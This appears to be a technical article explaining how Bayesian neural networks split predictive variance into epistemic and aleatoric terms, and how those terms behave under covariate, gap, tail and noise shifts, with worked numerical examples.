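# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in Bayesian neural network regression under distribution shift

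## Regression, two kinds of uncertainty and distribution shift

Regression predicts a number from an input, such as a patient's brain age from a scan or the number of cells in a microscope image. An ordinary neural network returns one number, with no indication of how far off it might be. A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over sets of weights, so each prediction comes with a spread. Researchers usually divide that spread into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true relation between input and output, and the right data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter in the output at a given input that would remain even if the true relation were known. The division matters most under distribution shift, when the data a network is used on differ from its training data.

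The practical reason to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is safety. Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, describe a system that recommends a treatment to a patient although its training data contain nobody of similar age or gender. The recommendation is a guess, but this isn't visible from the prediction alone. They propose withholding the recommendation when epistemic uncertainty passes a threshold. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, concede that the source of the uncertainty might be irrelevant to someone who has to decide immediately. The distinction becomes useful when one can refuse, wait or gather more data, because more records of similar patients reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

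### Counting cells

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) includes a regression task in which the input is a synthetic microscope image of 64 by 64 pixels and the target is the number of cells in it, from 1 to 200. Another task is to predict the angle of a chair in a picture, between 0 and 90 degrees.

Call the image x and the count y. The usual model, which Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, also adopt, is

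y = f(x) + ε(x),

where f(x) is the average count over all the situations that could have produced image x, and ε(x) is noise with mean zero and variance s²(x), often assumed Gaussian. The variance may depend on x. In an image with five cells, every cell is visible. In one with 180 they overlap, and the same bright smear might be three cells or four, so s²(x) is larger there. Statisticians call noise of this kind heteroscedastic, and noise with the same variance everywhere homoscedastic.

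The aleatoric uncertainty s²(x) does not depend on any trained network. Many regression networks have a second output, the variance head, which produces an estimate σ²(x) of it. Like the predicted mean, this estimate can be wrong because the network learns it from data. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers learn its statistics from historical records, so their model of the randomness is itself subject to epistemic uncertainty.

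### Where the line falls

Whether aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible depends on what one is allowed to change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes of objects that overlap on a single measurement. Given only that measurement, nobody can tell the classes apart in the overlap, however much data they collect. A second measurement separates the classes cleanly, and the apparent randomness disappears. In the cell example, a second image of the same cells at another focal depth might show that the smear was four cells. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

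Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory otherwise. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall under either label depending on the features and the class of model.

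That goes a little too far for regression with a fixed set of inputs, where the variance of y given x is a definite quantity, the same whichever model is used to estimate it. The choice of model still matters, because a straight line fitted to a curved relation leaves large residuals that can look exactly like noise. By the definitions above, these residuals are epistemic, since a better model would remove them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore distinguish two sources of epistemic uncertainty: the gap between the truth and the best function the model can represent, and the gap between that best function and the one actually learned. They call the first very difficult to capture, let alone quantify, and note that ordinary inference assumes it is absent. They consider this assumption reasonable for large neural networks, which can represent almost any function. It should still be checked,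 because Bayesian inference weighs only the functions its model contains.

### Bayesian neural networks in outline

Write θ for all the weights of a network and D for the training data. The calculation starts from a prior p(θ), a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, most often a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed outputs if the weights were θ. With Gaussian noise it is large when the network's means lie close to the observed counts, measured against its predicted variances. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

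p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

Taking logarithms makes this look familiar. The log posterior is a sum of squared errors, each divided by the noise variance and counted negatively, plus terms for the size of the variances and a penalty on large weights. Practitioners who train ordinary networks know that penalty as weight decay. Ordinary training looks for one good θ. Bayesian inference keeps every θ, weighted by its posterior probability, and predicts the output at a new input x* by averaging:

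p(y | x*, D) = ∫ p(y | x*, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Averaging predictions over hypotheses hides how much the hypotheses disagree. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a person who is certain that a coin is fair with one who considers every possible bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half, so they can be told apart only by looking at the separate hypotheses before averaging. The same is true of networks. Each posterior sample, meaning one set of weights drawn from the posterior, gives a mean and usually a variance at x*. The variance of the means across samples is the epistemic term, and the average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric term. Either computed term may not match the uncertainty it is named after.

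Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly. The denominator p(D) is an integral over all possible weights, and even ResNet-18, a modest image network, has about 11 million of them. Practitioners therefore use approximations:

- Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior.
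- The Laplace approximation trains one network in the usual way and fits a Gaussian around its final weights, using the curvature of the loss at that point.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during prediction as well as training, and treats each thinned network as a posterior sample.
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the log posterior to travel through the space of weights, visiting regions in proportion to their probability.
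- Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds calibrated noise to ordinary training steps, so that the successive weights serve as samples.
- A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data from different random starts and counts each as one sample.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that once each run has a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the optimisation that found that point, whereas older methods and software took ten or a hundred times as long. Most of their examples have millions of parameters, which is large for Bayesian inference but small for deep learning.

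*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that, in the classical framework, training fixes the posterior over weights and a new test input does not change it. Predictive uncertainty can still vary between inputs, because the functions those weights define can agree closely at one input and disagree widely at another. The paper's conclusion that a new input leaves predictive uncertainty unaffected is therefore too strong. However, Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee that the functions will disagree at unfamiliar inputs.

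### What can shift, and what an ideal observer would report

Judging a network's uncertainty under shift requires a standard that does not depend on the network. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It assumes that the true function is drawn from a known distribution, and applies Bayes' rule to that distribution and the observed sample. The resulting "reference posterior" describes every function that remains plausible given the data. A real network's posterior matches it only if the network has the right prior, the right likelihood and exact inference. Under squared error, the epistemic uncertainty of a deployed prediction has two components: the variance of the plausible functions at that input, and the squared distance between their average and the prediction. The second component is zero for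 an ideal observer, who reasons from the reference posterior.

**Covariate shift** is a change in which inputs occur, with the relation between input and output unchanged. A hospital that trained its model on city patients and now sees rural ones may face it. Where the new inputs are unlike the training inputs, many functions fit the old data and differ at the new point, so the ideal observer reports more epistemic uncertainty. For the aleatoric part, the right report is the true noise level at the new input. (If the data leave that level open too, the best available figure is its average over the plausible possibilities.)

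Average aleatoric uncertainty can rise under a covariate shift even when the distribution of labels at each input is unchanged. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs such a shift by including more of the intrinsically uncertain cases in the test set. The same happens if a laboratory starts sending in more crowded cell images. Yi and Bessa write that only epistemic uncertainty should rise under a distribution shift, which is a sensible rule of thumb but does not hold in these cases. A rise in the aleatoric term is an error only if it exceeds the rise in the true noise.

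**Gap and tail shifts** are the versions that Gustafsson and colleagues use for the cell and chair images. They leave part of the target range out of training and then test on the whole of it:

| Test | Targets in training | Targets in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cells, tail | 50 to 150 | 1 to 200 |
| Cells, gap | 1 to 50 and 150 to 200 | 1 to 200 |
| Chair angle, tail | 15° to 75° | 0° to 90° |
| Chair angle, gap | 0° to 30° and 60° to 90° | 0° to 90° |

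These tests are often treated as covariate shift, and they come close to it, but they select on y rather than x. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, notes that selecting cases by their features alone leaves the distribution of y given x unchanged. Selecting by the target changes that distribution. Suppose an image has a true average count of 150 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5. If training keeps only counts up to 150, the surviving counts for such images average about 146, with a standard deviation of about 3. Near the edge of the range, the training data therefore have a biased mean and too little noise. The effect shrinks when the image almost determines the count. Training also includes hardly any images whose true average count lies deep inside a gap, and for those the ideal observer reports high epistemic uncertainty and the true noise, as it should under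 covariate shift.

**Noise shift** is a change in the scatter of the output y at the same input, while the function f stays the same. It can come from a worn sensor that records y or a careless technician who supplies the reference counts. An observer who knows the sensor is worn reports more aleatoric uncertainty but no more epistemic uncertainty about f. An observer who sees only the training data and the new image has no reason to change either estimate, because the image looks the same as before. Detecting a noise shift requires other information, such as newly measured outputs.

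**A change in f itself** is harder still. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's coin example, repeated tosses reveal the coin's bias only if the coin stays the same. If it could be swapped at any moment, they judge that assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible. An ideal observer who considers a change in f possible would report extra epistemic uncertainty even at familiar inputs. The amount would depend on the observer's beliefs about such changes, and the old data cannot determine it.

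At inputs that never occur in training, covariate shift cannot be distinguished from a change in f. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) gives the formal reason. A conditional probability is arbitrary wherever the input has probability zero, so the training distribution does not define the relation there, and there is nothing to measure a change against. The assumption that f stayed the same at these inputs is often a good one (each cell still counts as one when there are more than 150), but it relies on knowledge of cells that the training set cannot provide.

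### Scoring the predictions

Three measures recur in the experiments. The first is the test log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the outputs that actually occurred. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and variance σ², one output y contributes

−½ log(2πσ²) − (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

A higher Gaussian log-likelihood is better. Suppose a prediction misses by 10 cells. It scores about −3.7 if the predicted standard deviation is 10, and about −14.1 if it is 2. If the miss is only one cell, the narrower prediction scores higher, at −1.7 against −3.2. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average score. The measure is attractive because its expected value is highest only when the mean and the variance are both correct (*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, 2025).

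Coverage is the share of true outputs that fall inside the predicted intervals. A Gaussian 90 per cent interval runs from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ and should contain about 90 per cent of the outputs. Lower coverage means the model is overconfident. Gustafsson and colleagues first adjust every method's intervals until they cover exactly 90 per cent of a validation set that resembles the training data, so a large drop on the test set suggests that the shift caused it. But coverage is an average over inputs, so intervals that are too wide for sparse images and too narrow for crowded ones can still average 90 per cent coverage.

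Interval length matters as well as coverage, because a model that always predicted "between 1 and 200 cells" would have perfect coverage but be useless. Of two methods with the same correct coverage, the one with shorter intervals is better.

All three measures assess the total predictive variance, the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric terms. Two models with the same means and total variances get the same Gaussian score even if the variance is entirely aleatoric in one and entirely epistemic in the other. Checking the split requires knowing the true noise, which ordinary datasets do not provide. For one problem, the deformation of a simulated material, Yi and Bessa measure the noise directly from the scatter of 100 simulation runs at each test input.

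## Splitting the predictive variance into two terms

Both terms come from a short piece of algebra. Fix an input x and one set of weights θ. The network then assigns y a mean μ(θ) and a variance σ²(θ). Write μ̄ for the average of μ(θ) over the posterior, which normally serves as the prediction. Any outcome y differs from μ̄ by a noise part and a disagreement part:

y − μ̄ = [y − μ(θ)] + [μ(θ) − μ̄].

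Now square both sides and average, over y with θ held fixed and then over θ. The noise part contributes the average of σ²(θ), and the disagreement part contributes the variance of μ(θ). The cross term vanishes, because with θ fixed the disagreement part is a constant and the noise part averages to zero. This leaves the law of total variance:

Var[y | x, D] = E[σ²(θ)] + Var[μ(θ)].

The aleatoric term is E[σ²(θ)] and the epistemic term is Var[μ(θ)]. The argument requires only that the variances be finite, so neither the noise nor the posterior has to be Gaussian.

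Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, work through a case simple enough to solve by hand. There is no input, the mean of y is unknown, and the noise variance σ² is known. With a Gaussian prior of variance τ² on the mean, n observations give a total predictive variance of

σ² + 1 / (n/σ² + 1/τ²).

If σ² and τ² are both 1, the predictive variance is 2 before any data, 1.1 after nine observations and 1.01 after 99. The noise contributes 1 throughout, while the epistemic term shrinks roughly as 1/n. Both terms behave as their names suggest, but in this example the model is correct and the noise level is known in advance, and neither is true of a neural network on real data.

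### Computing the terms

With a neural network, averages over samples replace the exact averages:

1. Draw M posterior samples θ₁, …, θ_M, or take the M members of a deep ensemble.
2. Run x through the network once per sample and record the mean μₘ and the variance σ²ₘ.
3. Average the means to get the prediction μ̄.
4. Average the variances to get the aleatoric term, (1/M) Σ σ²ₘ.
5. Average the squared distances of the means from μ̄ to get the epistemic term, (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

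The two terms add up to the total predictive variance, but their square roots, which have the same units as y, do not add up to the total standard deviation. If the network uses a single fitted noise variance instead of a variance head, the aleatoric term is the same at every input, so it cannot change under distribution shift.

The law of total variance is much older than its use in deep learning, which dates from about 2017. Dustin and Clarke cite a 1995 argument by the statistician David Draper that most authors consider only the average variance within a model and leave out the variance between models. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues derived the variance split for Bayesian neural networks, alongside a second version based on entropy. They cite Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper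 on computer vision, among others, for the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg trace the ensemble form, in which every member outputs a mean and a variance, to Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017). The variance split is now standard in regression, according to *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning.

### Three inputs

Take three test inputs and four posterior samples, in arbitrary units. The first input resembles the training data and the other two do not.

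| Input | Four means | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.50 |
| Shifted, samples disagree | 1, 3, 5, 3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.55 |
| Shifted, samples agree | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.50 |

At the second input, the means average 3. Their squared distances from that average are 4, 0, 4 and 0, so the epistemic term is 8/4 = 2.0. The four predicted variances are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, so the aleatoric term, their average, is 0.4. Disagreement among the means accounts for most of the total variance of 2.4, and a user who watches the epistemic term has good reason to distrust this prediction.

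At the third input, suppose the true value is 6. The prediction is 3.0, so the error is about six predicted standard deviations. A Gaussian with this variance gives an error that large a probability of about three in a billion. Yet the two terms are identical to those at the familiar input, and no threshold on either could separate the two cases. (At the second input, an outcome of 6 would have been less than two standard deviations away.)

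The law of total variance holds exactly at all three inputs, but it would also hold exactly for four untrained networks with random weights. Every average in it is taken over the model's own distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions are accurate. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) identifies the missing quantity as the squared bias. If we pick one of the networks at random and draw an outcome from its predicted distribution, the expected squared distance from that outcome to the true mean is the epistemic term plus the aleatoric term plus the squared bias. At the third input this sum is 0.005 + 0.25 + 9, and the model can compute only the first two terms.

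### Errors from sampling

Dividing by M gives the correct epistemic variance if the four networks are the whole distribution. *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) treats a deep ensemble this way. If the networks are instead samples from a larger posterior, dividing by M recovers on average only (M − 1)/M of its variance, or three quarters here. Dividing by M − 1 removes this bias and raises the epistemic terms in the table to about 0.007 and 2.7.

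Neither divisor reduces the scatter in the estimated variance. If the means are independent draws from a Gaussian, the estimate has a relative standard error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is 82 per cent with four samples, 47 per cent with ten and 14 per cent with a hundred. Even with the M − 1 correction, an estimate from four samples has a 95 per cent chance of falling between about 7 and 312 per cent of the true variance. The aleatoric term is usually steadier because it is a plain average of values that are often similar.

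The estimate is less reliable when hypotheses are rare or clustered. Suppose half the posterior puts the mean at 3 and the other half at 6. The variance of the means is then 2.25, but one time in eight all four samples come from the same half, and the epistemic term comes out near zero. With ten samples this happens about one time in 500. The agreement at the third input might therefore be either chance or a real feature of the posterior, and more samples would reveal disagreement only if it is chance.

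A different error arises when a network produces random draws of y and no explicit mean. The networks of Depeweg and colleagues are of this kind. They have the form

y = f(x, z; θ) + ε,

where ε is ordinary Gaussian noise and z is a latent variable, an extra random input that stands for unobserved influences on the output. Because z passes through the whole network, the noise can take shapes that a Gaussian variance head cannot produce, such as two separate peaks. During training the method infers a value of z for each data point. At a test input the outcome is unknown and says nothing about z, so the method draws z from its prior.

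Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) separate the terms in such a network by nested sampling in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They draw 200 sets of weights and, for each set, 200 values of z. The average of the 200 outputs from each set estimates that network's mean, and their variance estimates its noise. The spread of the 200 estimated means gives the epistemic term. This takes 40,000 passes through the network for each test input.

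Cutting the inner loop short has a price. An average of N noisy draws has a variance of its own, equal to the noise variance divided by N, and this adds to the real disagreement:

expected spread of the estimated means = Var[μ(θ)] + E[σ²(θ)]/N.

At the familiar input above, ten draws per network would add 0.25/10 = 0.025 to a true epistemic term of 0.005, so the estimate would be six times the true value. With 200 draws the addition is 0.00125, still a quarter of the true value. The inflation grows with the noise, so a noisy but familiar region can look unfamiliar. Subtracting the estimated noise variance divided by N removes this bias on average, although the result can be slightly negative when the networks' predictions are nearly the same.

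With enough draws, the estimates can be informative. One dataset in *Sensitivity Analysis* is used to predict the decay of a compressor in a naval gas turbine. Two of the inputs, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, have the same value in every record. The predicted mean barely depended on them, but the epistemic term was highly sensitive to both, because the effect of an input can't be estimated from data in which it never varies.

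### Uncertainty about the noise level

The epistemic term measures only how much the samples disagree about the mean. Suppose that at some unfamiliar input all the samples agree on the mean, but half predict a noise variance of 0.1 and half predict 10. The epistemic term is zero and the aleatoric term is (0.1 + 10)/2 = 5.05. A few dozen measurements at that input would show which variance was right, so by the definitions used here, uncertainty about the noise level is epistemic, but the variance split puts it in the aleatoric term.

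The value 5.05 is the correct contribution to the total because it is the expected squared error given those beliefs, but it is the wrong noise variance whether the true value is 0.1 or 10. A Gaussian 90 per cent interval built from it extends 3.7 units on either side of the mean. That interval would contain practically every outcome if the true variance is 0.1, but only about 76 per cent if it is 10.

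A rise in the aleatoric term far from the training data can therefore be coherent. Suppose every sample predicts a noise variance close to 1 near the data, while far away the predictions range from 0.1 to 10. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is still 1, but the average is higher because the large values raise it more than the small ones lower it. The aleatoric term grows even though no sample has learned that the noise increases in that direction. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for classification: where epistemic uncertainty is high, the noise might be high too, and averaging over the possibilities can give a high aleatoric estimate.

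Heiss and colleagues' experiments on text classification fit this account. With ensembles of 50 models, more training data lowered the epistemic estimate on all six datasets. The aleatoric estimate rose on some datasets and fell on others, rising slightly more often, although more examples cannot change the true noise. Heiss and colleagues explain that the aleatoric estimates made with less data were imprecise because so much else was still unknown. They also warn that the measures are noisy and that their experiments on this question are limited.

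The aleatoric term is an average of predicted variances, so a value of 5.05 could come from variances that are all close to 5.05 or from an average of 0.1 and 10. The individual variances from step 2 of the calculation show which is the case. At the second input in the table, they range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the aleatoric estimate of 0.4 is itself quite uncertain. Far from the training data, a variance head's predictions depend on how it was trained and need not be sensible estimates of the noise.

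### Other splits of the same total

The model and the data determine the total predictive variance, but the two terms also depend on what one holds constant when taking the inner average. Dustin and Clarke call this a conservation law because different choices move variance between the terms without changing their sum.

The second input shows how this works. Suppose the four samples come from two network architectures, with the means 1 and 3 from one and 5 and 3 from the other. The averages for the two architectures are 2 and 4, and their variance is 1.0. Within each architecture the means also have a variance of 1.0, and the noise adds 0.4. The total of 2.4 now has three parts:

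2.4 = 1.0 (between architectures) + 1.0 (between weights within an architecture) + 0.4 (noise).

Someone who held only the architecture constant would report an epistemic term of 1.0 and an aleatoric term of 1.4. The arithmetic is right, but the 1.4 includes disagreement that more data could remove. This can easily happen when, for example, each member of an ensemble is itself a Bayesian network that reports one overall variance.

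Latent variables raise the same issue. Let y = a + z + ε, where the weight a has posterior variance 0.5, the latent variable z has variance 2.0 and the noise ε has variance 0.1. Holding only the weight constant gives an epistemic term of 0.5 and an aleatoric term of 2.1. Holding both the weight and z constant gives 2.5 and 0.1. Depeweg and colleagues hold only the weights constant, which is the right choice if z stands for influences that nobody measures. More records of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty about a, but not about the value of z in a new case.

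Alamri and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in ensembles. If an engineer plans to deploy one member but has not decided which, disagreement between members appears as a separate epistemic term. If the engineer deploys the whole ensemble as a single predictor, the same disagreement becomes part of that predictor's internal spread, which is conventionally labeled aleatoric. They rightly conclude that a formula alone does not make a quantity epistemic. But combining four networks into one predictor provides no new information about the true relation between x and y, so the 2.0 for the second input remains reducible either way. For a user who wants to know whether more data would help, it is usually right to hold all the weights constant and nothing else.

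### Entropy instead of variance

The second version of the split that Depeweg and colleagues derived measures spread by differential entropy, H = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy. For a Gaussian this is ½ log(2πeσ²), so it depends on the logarithm of the variance. The total is the entropy of the averaged predictive distribution, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate networks' distributions. The difference is the mutual information between the output and the weights:

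I(y; θ) = H[y | x, D] − E[H[y | x, θ]].

Mutual information measures how much we expect to learn about the weights by observing y at this input, so it is a natural guide to which data to collect next. In one test, Depeweg and colleagues generated 750 points from a sine curve with input-dependent noise, clustered in three places with few points in between. The mutual information was high where data were scarce. The total entropy did not pick out those regions because the noise obscured them.

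An entropy-based split counts disagreement about the noise as epistemic uncertainty. In the example with variances of 0.1 and 10 and identical means, the variance-based epistemic term is zero, but the mutual information is about 0.43 nats (units based on natural logarithms), out of a maximum of 0.69 for two equally likely hypotheses. More generally, two hypotheses can have the same mean and the same variance but peaks in different places. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) point out in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* that the variance split misses this disagreement entirely. Networks with a single Gaussian output cannot disagree in this way, because the mean and variance determine a Gaussian completely.

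Entropy has several drawbacks of its own:

- The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. For a Gaussian this happens when the variance is below about 0.059, so a precise enough sensor has negative aleatoric uncertainty.
- Entropy depends on the units. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) calls it a relative measure for this reason. Changing from metres to centimetres adds log 100 to the total and to the aleatoric part, although the mutual information stays the same. The epistemic share of the total therefore has no fixed meaning, whereas with variances it does.
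- The average of several Gaussians has no closed formula for its entropy. Depeweg and colleagues estimate it from the distances between sampled outputs, which is difficult in many dimensions. Guilhoto and colleagues combine known upper and lower bounds to get a figure that the true mutual information cannot fall below.
- With M equally weighted samples, the mutual information cannot exceed log M. Once four networks' predictions no longer overlap, moving them ten times further apart adds nothing, while the variance-based term grows a hundredfold.

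The ceiling matters under distribution shift because an entropy-based measure from a small ensemble may detect that an input is unfamiliar without indicating how large the error could be.

### Scoring rules and axioms

Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, derive both versions from proper scoring rules. A proper scoring rule is a penalty for probabilistic predictions whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true distribution. Because outcomes are random, even the true distribution incurs some expected penalty, which is the aleatoric part. Any additional expected penalty the model incurs is the epistemic part. The true distribution is unknown, so they use the posterior samples in its place. Squared error then gives the variance version, and the logarithmic score gives the entropy version.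 Other rules, such as the continuous ranked probability score, which compares cumulative distributions, give new measures.

One of their formulas could mislead a reader who compares numbers across papers. When one posterior sample serves as the prediction and another as the truth, the epistemic measure under squared error is twice the variance of the means, which would be 4.0 at the second input. When the average of all the samples is the prediction, the measure is the usual 2.0. Both forms rank inputs the same way, but a threshold chosen for one will be wrong for the other.

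Bülte and colleagues instead list properties that a good uncertainty measure should have. Uncertainty should never be negative. Epistemic uncertainty should be zero only if the posterior has settled on a single distribution for y. It should grow, or at least not shrink, when the predicted parameters spread out around the same average, and stay the same when they all shift by the same amount. Aleatoric uncertainty should increase with the noise variance.

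Neither version satisfies the whole list. Variance is never negative, but in the example with variances of 0.1 and 10 its epistemic term is zero even though the posterior has not settled on either value. Entropy handles that case, but it can be negative, and its epistemic term, the mutual information, falls when all the predicted variances rise together. If the means have a Gaussian spread with variance 1 and the noise variance is also 1, the mutual information is ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats. Raising the noise variance to 4 reduces it to 0.11, while the variance-based term stays at 1. Fishkov and colleagues saw the same pattern when they shifted the predicted variances upwards in a controlled test, and they considered a constant value preferable to a falling one. The fall is reasonable when choosing what to measure next, because a noisier observation provides less information. It is a poor property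 in a warning signal, because the networks still disagree about the mean as much as before.

The axioms are useful mainly for exposing such differences. They require epistemic uncertainty to respond to doubt about any parameter, which makes sense for someone who needs the full distribution of y. This requirement matters less to someone who only wants to know how far f(x) might lie from the prediction, since the relevant quantity is then the variance of the means. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, a later paper by the same group (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2026), lets the user make this choice by selecting a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two outcomes. The kernel determines how strongly the uncertainty measure responds to extreme values or unfamiliar inputs.

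How much the choice matters in practice depends on the task. Fishkov and colleagues trained deep ensembles to read the four-digit number in a mosaic of handwritten digits, then mixed in images from other datasets. They evaluated each measure by the probability that an unfamiliar image receives a higher value than a familiar one. The epistemic measure scored 0.820 under squared error and 0.827 under the logarithmic score, a difference within the margin of error. The average predicted variance scored 0.714.

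The gap was wider in a test of which predictions to reject as inaccurate, where lower scores are better. The epistemic measure scored 0.325 under squared error and 0.397 under the logarithmic score, with margins of less than 0.01. This is probably because the logarithmic version measures disagreement relative to the noise, and so gives lower values to noisy inputs, where large errors are common. Total uncertainty under squared error did slightly better, at 0.320, because an inaccurate prediction can result from either kind of uncertainty.

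## What an exact posterior says about unfamiliar inputs

Too few samples can distort the epistemic term, but even an exact posterior may give a poor warning far from the training data. Linear regression is the easiest place to check this, because its posterior has a closed formula. The model is

y = wᵀφ(x) + ε,

where φ(x) is a vector of features computed from the input, w is a vector of weights and ε is Gaussian noise with known variance σ². A neural network in which only the last layer is Bayesian has the same form, with the earlier layers supplying the features. If the prior on w is Gaussian with covariance S₀, the posterior is also Gaussian, and its covariance S satisfies

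S⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/σ²,

where each row of Φ holds the features of one training input. A posterior sample w predicts the mean wᵀφ(x), so the epistemic term is φ(x)ᵀSφ(x). The aleatoric term is σ² everywhere.

### A straight line far from its data

Take a line with an intercept, φ(x) = (1, x), with noise variance 1 and a flat prior, which means S₀⁻¹ = 0. Suppose the 100 training inputs have mean 0 and mean square 1. Then ΦᵀΦ is 100 times the identity matrix, and the epistemic term is

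(1 + x²)/100.

The epistemic term is 0.01 at x = 0 and 1.01 at x = 10. The 1 in the formula comes from uncertainty about the height of the line, and the x² comes from uncertainty about its slope, because a small error in the slope grows with distance. The term is therefore about a hundred times larger at the unfamiliar input, even though the model is given no label marking x = 10 as unfamiliar.

With 10,000 training points from the same place, the term at x = 10 falls to 101/10,000, or 0.0101, which is about what it was at x = 0 before. It falls even though nobody has measured anything near x = 10, because the formula assumes the relation is a straight line, and data near zero determine a straight line's height everywhere. If the true relation bends beyond x = 3, the prediction at x = 10 is wrong, but the term is still 0.0101.

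The same data give a different epistemic variance under a different set of candidate functions. With 100 points and Gaussian inputs, adding x² as a third feature changes the epistemic term to (1.5 + x⁴/2)/100, which is 0.015 at x = 0 but 50 at x = 10. The two models hardly differ near the data, but at x = 10 the new model's epistemic variance is fifty times the original's, and each value is correct if its model's assumption is. The epistemic term at an unfamiliar input therefore depends on the assumed functions at least as much as on the data.

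If the model's assumptions hold, the epistemic term is a good guide to what to measure next. In the straight-line model with 100 points, a single new reading at x = 10 lowers the term there from 1.01 to 0.50. It would take about 100 more readings from the old region to get the same reduction.

### Why the residuals do not matter

The formula for S does not include the training outputs. If σ² is fixed, two sets of 100 points with the same inputs produce the same epistemic term, even if one set lies close to the line and the other lies far from it.

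*Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (Procházka, 2026) shows that, for Bayesian last layers more generally, the covariance of the best Gaussian approximation to the posterior depends on the inputs and not on the residuals, at a fixed mean and noise level. This is because the covariance depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood, meaning how sharply the fit worsens as the prediction f moves. For Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood is −(y − f)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so its curvature in f is −1/σ² for any y. The result also covers the standard models for counts and binary outcomes.

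Practitioners usually estimate σ² from the residuals, so a bad fit raises the epistemic term, but by the same factor at every input, not specifically where the fit is bad. In a neural network, the outputs also affect the features during training. Once the features are fixed, the average epistemic term over the training inputs cannot exceed σ² times the number of features divided by the number of data points. In the line example, the average equals this bound, 2/100.

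Epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, but it can worsen the predictive score. Procházka illustrates this with forecasts whose errors grow with the number of days ahead. A model with one noise level and an exact posterior puts a band of nearly constant width around them. Treating S instead as a set of free parameters, chosen to maximise the log-likelihood of the training outputs under the total variance σ² + φ(x)ᵀSφ(x), makes the band widen with the horizon, as it should.

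When data are plentiful and S is flexible enough, the gain is half the difference between the logarithm of the average noise variance and the average logarithm of the variance. If the variance is 1 for half the inputs and 9 for the other half, the gain is about 0.26 nats per prediction. Procházka's measured gains on regression datasets are similar, typically tenths of a nat.

But S is no longer a posterior covariance. The quantity φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) now describes the scatter of the training outputs, which is noise rather than epistemic uncertainty, so more data will not shrink it. Procházka makes the same point, and finds that the retrained covariance is also worse at flagging shifted inputs. A variance head scores about as well in the forecasting illustration and allows S to remain a posterior covariance. Another solution, which Procházka tests, is to keep two matrices, one trained for the score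 and one computed from the posterior formula on the same features.

### Inputs that never varied

If a pixel is zero in every training image, its column of Φ in the linear model contains only zeros, so its weight w keeps its prior distribution however many training images there are. If the pixel has brightness v in a test image, it adds w·v to the prediction. With a prior centred on zero, this leaves the average prediction unchanged and increases the epistemic term by v² times the prior variance of w.

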